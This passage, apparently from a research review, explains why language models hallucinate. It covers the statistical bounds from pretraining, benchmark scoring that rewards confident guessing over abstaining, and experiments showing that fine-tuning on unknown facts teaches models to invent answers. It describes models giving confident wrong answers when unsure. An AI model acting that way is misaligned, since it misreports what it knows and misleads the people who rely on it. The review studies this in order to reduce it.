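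Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive prompts and can abstain. Suppose the pretraining data contain $N$ examples about birthdays, and 20% of these are the only one that gives that person's birthday. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is then 20%. With a probability of at least 99%, a base model satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

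where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has, here 364. If the corrections are small, the model should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The corrections are small only for a large dataset. With 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With 1 million examples it is below 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. The bound can't be much stronger under these assumptions, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate.

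The model may remember every birthday it saw once. The errors counted in the proof come from people whose birthdays it never saw, and the single mentions only indicate how many such people there are. The 20% figure also depends on users asking about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If they ask about obscure people more often, the error rate could be much higher.

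The theorem already allows for pretraining text that includes "I don't know", so adding such text would not remove the bound on these errors. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the text does, but not necessarily when it lacks the answer.

The theory does not explain errors on facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, or on facts that follow from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for faithfulness errors, since one could check a summary against the document and discard it if it contains mistakes.

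Yet models make errors that the singleton rate doesn't explain. Books and articles usually appear in many catalogs and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, but invented references have been a prominent problem. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers whom a court fined $5,000 for submitting research with made-up cases. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every reference accurately, even if it saw each one several times.

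Kalai and colleagues classify such cases as errors from poor models. Their clearest example is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model gives each ending the same probability in both sentences and is wrong at least half the time on average. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that could use the start of the sentence would get both right.

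In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, although the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

These cases make it hard to predict a real model's error rate from the theory. The 20% is also hypothetical. Measuring it in a real dataset would require recognizing the same fact in different wordings, and the result would still be only a minimum for one type of error. Kalai and colleagues cite an experimental study by Miao and Kearns (2026) as largely confirming the relationship between hallucination, single mentions and calibration. The study supports the mechanism but doesn't provide a count for a commercial model.

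### Why guessing pays on most tests

Training after pretraining could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because they compare models by accuracy. Under that metric, a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining, even when the guess is a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

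"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten prominent benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair response that has problems such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts.

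A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering pays only when the chance of being right, $q$, is above $L/(1+L)$. A test designer who wants a threshold of $t$ can solve for the penalty:

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score for answering is then

$$q - \frac{t}{1-t}(1-q) = \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above $t$. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, for example. The designer can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving $t$ points for abstaining, since answering is then worth $q$ and abstaining is worth $t$.

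Some multiple-choice exams use a version of this rule. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests language models with a penalty of $1/(N-1)$ on questions with $N$ options, which corresponds to a threshold of $1/N$. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point and a random guess has an expected score of zero. This removes the reward for blind guessing, but a model that is only 30% sure should still answer.

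The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing an elevator's weight limit. They propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in each question so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. If the rule is hidden, the penalty for wrong answers determines whether a model that abstains more often scores higher than one that guesses more often.

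Their 2026 experiment tests whether developers would have reason to adopt a simple remedy. Each of four models answered the SimpleQA questions twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention the scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty of 1, without check | Score with penalty of 1, with check |
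|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included a penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

When the researchers stated the rule in the question, the check improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they instructed the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead. That gain in accuracy came from a second attempt, not from abstaining.

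Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough either. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues also ran two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA. With no scoring rule in the question, one of them, GPT-5-mini, answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When they told it to guess if unsure, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% incorrectly. Correct answers rose by about 6 points and errors by about 56, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, which suggests the model had mostly been right to abstain.

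The claim that tests perpetuate hallucination also assumes that developers train their models to maximize accuracy. The arithmetic proves only that guessing maximizes it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained so often that it scored lower than the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Experiments that change the training reward test the incentive more directly.

### Rewards for hedged answers

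The same arithmetic can reveal problems in a proposed training reward. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Schulman (2023) suggested rewarding a model according to whether its answer is correct and whether it hedges. A correct answer earns 1 point if stated plainly and 0.5 if hedged. A wrong answer loses 4 points if stated plainly and 2 if hedged. Declining to answer earns 0.

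If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the expected rewards are

$$\text{plain: } q - 4(1-q) = 5q - 4, \qquad \text{hedged: } 0.5q - 2(1-q) = 2.5q - 2.$$

The expected reward for hedging is always half the expected reward for a plain answer. Both are zero at $q = 80\%$, the same as the reward for declining. The model should therefore answer plainly above 80% and decline below it, so hedging is never strictly the best choice.

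A smaller penalty for hedged errors would fix this. The last column of the table shows the expected reward for hedging if a hedged wrong answer lost 1 point instead of 2.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | No answer | Hedged answer with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 70% | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
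| 90% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

With the smaller penalty, hedging is best when the chance of being right is between about 67% and 86%. A model trained on the original rewards might still learn to hedge for a while, since below 80% a hedged answer loses less than a plain one. But a model that fully learned those rewards would have no incentive to say "I think it's Weghorst, but I'm not sure", which is often the most useful answer for a person.

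### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They define a formal world in which a computable function gives the correct output for every input, and a model hallucinates whenever its output differs from that function's. Since no language model can learn all computable functions, they conclude that every model must hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver.

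The main idea is diagonalization, a standard technique in the theory of computation. Given any list of models that a computer program could generate, we can number the models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. A variation of the argument makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

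The argument is mathematically valid, but it has little bearing on questions such as when someone was born. Its correct answers are chosen specifically to make the models on the list fail. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else, much as the definition in the survey by Li and colleagues does.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model which never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator to give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else instead of, for example, making up a birthday. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and only because pretraining makes them calibrated. Kalai and Vempala had also warned against taking their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

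In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains the errors people encounter. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a million words would be wrong on infinitely many questions, but hardly any user would notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible. This is compatible with the birthday result because their proof requires data that cover the facts people ask about, and some birthdays aren't on record anywhere.

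*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) cites the inevitability proof as a reason to rely on document retrieval and human oversight. Both can be useful, but the proof is a poor argument for retrieval because a language model combined with a search engine is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument applies to it too.

The reply about abstention also has a weakness, since a model that declines to answer nearly every question is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how many questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it never hallucinates. That number depends partly on whether a program can separate questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no, and for some sets of questions no program can. Kalai and colleagues describe related proofs that, for many types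 of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid text or fails to produce the full range of valid text.

None of these proofs shows how best to teach a model when to abstain. Supervised fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning can all move a model away from the calibration that pretraining produces, which removes the theoretical lower bound on its error rate. But under the theorem, a model with a $\delta$ of 1 could either decline every question it can't answer or give everyone the same wrong birthday.

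## Experiments that fine-tune models on facts they do not know

Surveys often say that supervised fine-tuning trains models to state facts they haven't stored. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by varying how many of the training facts were new to a model while keeping the amount of training data the same. Most later experiments build on their method.

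### Sorting questions by what the model already knows

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most likely token, plus 16 answers sampled at random, or 170 answers per question in total. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

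| Category | Likeliest answers | Random samples | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
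| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The model's answers to the question about Benedict included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The Unknown label seems accurate, because when Gekhman and colleagues later trained models on a single category each, none got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

They fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers and varied the share of Unknown questions from none to all. No person, place or other answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the training could not supply the test answers. When one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, it was mostly because it failed on facts the base model already had.

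### Slow learning, then growing damage

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. When half the training examples were unknown, this accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 epochs, by which time the model had memorized all the training examples.

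The damage was much worse when all the training facts were unknown. Test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest, 50 epochs did little harm, so long training alone doesn't explain the damage. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped early, because the model had barely begun to learn them. The harm therefore came mostly from memorizing the unknown facts rather than from their presence in the data.

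Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear formula. If $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and $u$ is the same share for unknown examples, then

$$\text{test accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

When half the facts in the training set are unknown to the model, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned all the facts. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but its prediction of 28.6% for a model that has memorized a training set of only unknown facts is almost three points too high.

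Stopping training early is an easy way to avoid most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well when the training data mix many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. Developers can also filter out unknown facts, but filtering too strictly can lower accuracy. Training only on HighlyKnown facts gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training only on MaybeKnown facts. The difference came mostly from MaybeKnown test questions, which suggests that training on facts a model recalls only some of the time helps it recall similar facts.

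Training on facts a model only partly knows can also cause some forgetting. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open models only on MaybeKnown facts and then re-categorized all the questions. About 21% of the HighlyKnown facts fell to a lower category in Qwen2-7B, and about 14% did in LLaMA3-8B. Part of this drop is noise, since some questions change category even when the same model is retested.

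Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data. Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on these too, though by less than half as much. Training a model to answer where an obscure place is located could therefore make it worse at saying who founded a company. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that are not based on what it knows.

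### What models say when they don't know

That interpretation is a form of the imitation hypothesis, which Zhang and colleagues call behavior cloning. Leo Gao's 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* gives an early version, pointing out that the people who write demonstrations may know more than the model.

The hypothesis is mainly about questions the model can't answer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured how often it lost answers it already had. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied unfamiliar questions directly, using the open model Llama 2 7B.

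Their explanation starts with the training penalty. When a question is unfamiliar, the model has no stored association that points to the right answer. It can still lower its penalty by learning which answers are common among unfamiliar examples. If a share $f(y)$ of those examples have the answer $y$, and the model gives every unfamiliar question the same probabilities $P(y)$, its average penalty is

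$$-\sum_y f(y)\,\log P(y),$$

which is lowest when $P$ equals $f$. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". Suppose that half of the unfamiliar training questions have the answer B and half have the answer C. A model that gives B and C a probability of 50% each has an average penalty of 0.69, while one that spreads its guess evenly over A, B, C and D has a penalty of 1.39.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, they were spread evenly for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward 25% for each letter, while the second's moved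 toward 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the right answer was A or D.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions, the model increasingly gave that response to less familiar questions instead of a wrong answer. In a control with the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, the model's tendency to decline no longer depended on how familiar the question was.

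Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong answer lost 3, so a random guess among four options had an expected reward of $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when it lost none. Reward models also scored unfamiliar answers the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data were scored. If all of those examples were correct answers, the reward model increasingly gave high scores to unfamiliar answers that were wrong.

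These results are good evidence that unfamiliar training examples control what a model says when it doesn't know the answer. They don't show that such examples make the model wrong more often, because a model that doesn't know the answer may well be wrong whether it guesses B or D. The practical difference is whether the model invents an answer or abstains, which the training labels largely determined in these experiments.

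### How the damage spreads

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly which facts were in its training data. The model had 44 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with about 7 billion for Llama 2 7B. Before any fine-tuning, it began making confident, false predictions about people who were not in its training data at the same time as it began learning facts about those who were. It was still less confident about the unfamiliar people, so its confidence remained somewhat informative.

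When Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. In PaLM 2-S the damage came later. With only unknown training facts, the model still got 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions right at the early stopping point. The tiny model may have been more fragile because it had learned nothing except biographies.

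Language models have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text, for example from a person's name to the place where their birthday should appear. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to store many facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. They also reproduced the collapse in a simple network with no attention layers, which suggests that new facts mainly corrupt what the feed-forward layers store.

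How much accuracy the model loses depends on which kind of fact is new. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university major and university. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on facts about 2,000 of these people and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four kinds of fact, using unknown people for only one kind in each run. The table shows accuracy on questions about people the model had learned about in pretraining but who were not in the fine-tuning data. The last column is for real-world questions based on Wikidata.

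| Unknown facts in fine-tuning | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Birth years | 25.2% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 43.0% | 17.9% |
| Death years | 52.1% | 32.2% | 51.1% | 42.6% | 16.8% |
| Majors | 53.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 44.5% | 16.5% |
| Universities | 52.8% | 63.5% | 50.8% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy more than halved for the kind of fact that was unknown, but fell by only about 1.5 points on average for the other three kinds. The model had been trained on those three kinds for people it knew, which probably limited the loss. Accuracy on the real-world questions, which had no such training, fell by about 3.5 points on average. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with real facts.

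Known examples of the same kind of fact also limited the damage. Dang and colleagues replaced part of the data for one kind of fact with unknown examples, then either kept or deleted the remaining known examples. Deleting them did much more harm than keeping them, even when there were few unknown examples. A small batch of product codes that are all new to the model could therefore do more damage than its share of the training data suggests.

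The effect extended to questions that require a short chain of reasoning. For example, to give the year of the tenth anniversary of a person's death, the model has to recall the year of death and add ten. Accuracy on this task fell from 67.7% to 9.1% after the model was fine-tuned on it with unknown people. Averaged over all twelve reasoning tasks, accuracy on the affected task fell from about 70% to 39%.

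Dang and colleagues also found that the damage spreads more through similar wording than through similar meaning. They measured how far accuracy dropped on variants of each reasoning question after training on the original question about unknown people. For variants with similar wording, accuracy dropped by 18.8% when the meaning was the same and 16.6% when it was different. For variants with different wording, the drops were only 6.7% and 5.9%. So training on the odd-number version of "Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an even number?" would be more likely to reduce accuracy on this question than on a thorough paraphrase of the odd-number version.

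Their account of the mechanism differs from that of Zucchet and colleagues. They found that models trained on unknown facts attended less to the person's name in the question, and that this drop tended to be larger in models that lost more accuracy. Forcing the attention layers to keep producing similar output reduced the errors. However, on the real-world questions this improved accuracy even though attention to the names fell further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation. The two teams also used very different models, and the same training could plausibly damage both retrieval and storage.

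As a remedy, Dang and colleagues saved some known examples for the end of fine-tuning. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Mixing the same examples in from the start worked less well.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues treat this damage as forgetting, a problem researchers had long studied in other neural networks. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four kinds: the country a place is in, a country's capital, a work's language, and a work's country of origin. They then tested the model on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

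In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78%. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

Self-distillation avoided most of this loss. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy, called the teacher. They then trained the model on all the facts, with an extra penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

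$$\text{total penalty} = \text{usual next-token penalty} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the teacher's predictions}.$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and $\lambda$ was 1. Suppose the training data place a new town in Greece, but the teacher gives Italy the highest probability. The usual penalty pushes the model toward Greece, while the extra penalty discourages unnecessary changes to the other probabilities. To answer correctly, the model only has to make Greece the most likely answer. The method compares predictions on the fine-tuning examples, so it doesn't need the original pretraining data.

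With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak. The table compares self-distillation with other methods, using the settings Kaplan and colleagues chose for each.

| What training could change | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (ordinary SFT) | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
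| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Everything, with a penalty for moving away from earlier parameter values | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Small added components (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Everything, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the held-out facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. The model still learned the question format and answered 95% of the known training questions correctly. This method is therefore suitable for teaching a model a style or task, but can't be used to teach it new facts, such as details of a company's new products. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 24% of the new facts and scored 88% on the held-out ones, so forgetting rose with the amount of new material learned.

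The paper is inconsistent about which parameters to freeze. In an appendix on larger models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention parameters isn't enough to prevent forgetting, and that only one of the four groups of these parameters should change. But in their detailed results, training all four groups preserved 93.1% accuracy, slightly more than training any single group, so it's worth checking that the method works when using it on a larger model.

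Self-distillation has more support. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on held-out facts was 11 to 12 points lower after ordinary fine-tuning than after training on known facts alone, but 2 to 3 points lower after self-distillation. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell further under ordinary fine-tuning, by 18 to 19 points, and self-distillation prevented about 90% of that loss.

Training only on well-known facts can also reduce accuracy on less familiar ones. Qwen 2.5-1.5B's accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from about 15% to 17% before training to 4% or 5% when the training data contained only HighlyKnown facts, but stayed at about 14% when the data also contained unknown facts. Together with the benefit of MaybeKnown examples for PaLM 2-S, this suggests that developers shouldn't remove all difficult examples from the training data.

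### A test on ordinary instructions

Real fine-tuning data contain requests for emails, explanations and advice, with facts scattered among them. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a machine-written instruction set. They used another language model to compare its responses to 200 instructions with reference responses, and measured its factual accuracy on 229 questions that the base model knew well.

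| Model | Response preferred to the reference | Final accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation seems to have no drawback here, while training only the attention layers gives the best factual accuracy but responses that are preferred somewhat less often. The differences are small, though. The same base model scored between 37.8% and 39.8% in repeated preference tests, so self-distillation's 1.8-point lead over ordinary SFT could be noise.

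Kaplan and colleagues emphasize that ordinary SFT lost 7.4 points of factual accuracy from its peak of 86.9%, which it reached after the third of five epochs. It finished 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the base model. If training had stopped after the third epoch, ordinary SFT would have had the highest factual accuracy in the table, although its responses might have been less popular. For realistic data, early stopping may therefore be a serious alternative to self-distillation.

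### Imitation, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues also tested three explanations for the loss of known facts:

- **Imitation:** the model learns to answer whether or not it has a basis for the answer. Any set of unknown facts should then do similar harm.
- **Limited capacity:** the model has little room left, so new facts displace old ones. The harm should then depend on how many facts it learns.
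- **Interference:** the model stores similar names in similar ways, so changing what it associates with one name also changes what it associates with others. The harm should then depend on how closely the new names resemble the old ones.

To separate these, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question format and training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts either way.

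Fine-tuning on a million new facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. When random identifiers replaced the names, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Changing the answers from real countries to invented ones or random labels made little difference, so the drop in accuracy depended mainly on the place names.

Partly realistic names had intermediate effects. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each type. They also measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

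| Type of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference. It also counts against a simple capacity limit, because the model could store a million facts about random identifiers with little loss of old ones.

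Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model of memory in which each subject has a key, a list of numbers that represents it. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. With $M$ new facts whose mean squared overlap with Milan is $\overline{\rho^2}$, the accumulated interference is

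$$S = M \times \overline{\rho^2}.$$

The risk that the model forgets that Milan is in Italy rises with $\sqrt{S}$ and falls with its initial confidence in that fact. Doubling every overlap would therefore do as much harm as teaching four times as many facts. The effect of confidence also explains why the model forgot more of the facts it was less confident about.

The formula correctly predicts the order of the results but not their size. With the similarities in the table as overlaps, it predicts that a million random identifiers should cause about as much interference as 400,000 realistic names. In the experiment, the million identifiers did less harm than 10,000 realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues say their model predicts only which conditions cause more forgetting.

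Interference seems to depend on the question as well as on how similar the names are. All the people that Dang and colleagues invented had names of the same type, yet fine-tuning on unknown birth years did much more harm to answers about birth years than to answers about universities. Kaplan and colleagues used one question format throughout, so their experiment could not show this.

Their results suggest that imitation isn't the main reason models lose known facts. They don't refute imitation as a reason models make things up, because the researchers counted only lost facts as hallucinations. A model trained on random identifiers could remember that Milan is in Italy and still invent a country for a village it has never encountered. Kang and colleagues studied unfamiliar questions like the one about the village, and their models did imitate the training answers. To compare the explanations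 directly, researchers could train one model on realistic names and another on random identifiers, allow both to decline to answer, and ask them about obscure real villages.

The two explanations also call for different remedies. Self-distillation keeps a model close to an earlier copy of itself, which helps if that copy answered correctly. It offers no obvious protection if the earlier copy would also have made up the answer, such as a person's birthday.

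### Small models and short answers

Most of these experiments used models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial models. Dang and colleagues repeated their main tests on a 32-billion-parameter model and report the same conclusions. Most of the models also answered without reasoning first. Kaplan and colleagues note that fine-tuning may block access to a fact without erasing it, and that reasoning can sometimes recover such facts. A model that reasons first might therefore lose fewer correct answers after fine-tuning.

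The short answers are easy to score but exclude most of what people use language models for. Sorting facts into known and unknown would be much harder if the answers were whole essays. The scoring also requires exact wording, so it can reject acceptable answers. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 of the base model's answers that didn't match the reference, 90 were wrong, but the other 10 were paraphrases or were more specific or less specific than the reference.

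Evidence on longer answers comes from released models, with less control over the training data. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on scientific material with the general models they came from. Each model wrote 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 topics and then supplied references. The scientific models did worse overall on factual support and references, but the results for factual support varied between pairs. For example, one measure of factual support was 0.656 for the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and 0.655 for its scientific version, SciTulu.

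References got worse in every pair. On a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model cites enough publications that exist, Tulu 2 got 0.30 and SciTulu 0.18. This fits the idea that fine-tuning can teach a model to produce scholarly-looking text without the facts behind it. But Abu Ahmad and colleagues didn't sort the training facts by whether the models already knew them, so the decline could also come from other differences in training.

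## Trials of supervised fine-tuning as a remedy

Unfamiliar training examples largely determine what a model says when it lacks an answer, so developers can try to reduce hallucination by changing those examples. They can replace the answers with "I don't know" to train the model to abstain, or remove the unfamiliar facts and train on the rest. Both methods have reduced errors in trials. Their usefulness depends on how many correct answers the model loses and whether it still abstains appropriately on questions unlike its training data.

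### Turning a failed question into "I don't know"

Abstention training starts by testing the model. If a developer asks it ten times where the French architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, and gets the correct answer, Paris, three times and Lyon seven times, the developer needs a rule for whether three correct answers out of ten count as knowledge. Researchers have chosen very different rules.

- Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, require ten right answers out of ten. The training answer for this question becomes a fixed sentence saying that it is beyond the model's knowledge.
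- Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, accept one right answer out of ten in their simplest version, so the training answer is Paris. Another version uses all ten attempts: three copies of the question with the answer Paris and seven with an apology for not being able to answer.
- Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, ask only once. If the model says Lyon, their main version keeps the true answer and adds "I am unsure". A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

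The developer repeats this for thousands of questions and then fine-tunes the model on the results in the usual way. In the R-Tuning experiments, a model fine-tuned on true answers gave Lyon as the place where Le Bas died, while the R-Tuning-R model generated "It is impossible to know."

That reply is better than answering "Lyon", but it is still false, because the place of death is on record. R-Tuning-R uses 16 stock phrases, including "There is much debate" and "There is no scientific evidence". These suit questions that nobody can answer, but they are small hallucinations when the answer is known and a particular model just doesn't know it. A scoring program that looks for such phrases will still count them as honest abstentions.

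### What abstention costs

Zhang, Diao and colleagues report the R-Tuning-R model's accuracy only on the questions it answered, along with the share it answered. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions it got right. The table shows this result for LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, on MMLU and on ParaRel, a set of short questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. The researchers split each set by subject and trained on only some of the subjects. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned on the true answers.

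| Test questions | Ordinary SFT: right | Ordinary SFT: wrong | R-Tuning-R: right | R-Tuning-R: wrong | R-Tuning-R: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 66.5% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 41.8% | 58.2% | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 43.0% | 57.0% | 24.4% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51.2% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 15.8% | 51.7% |

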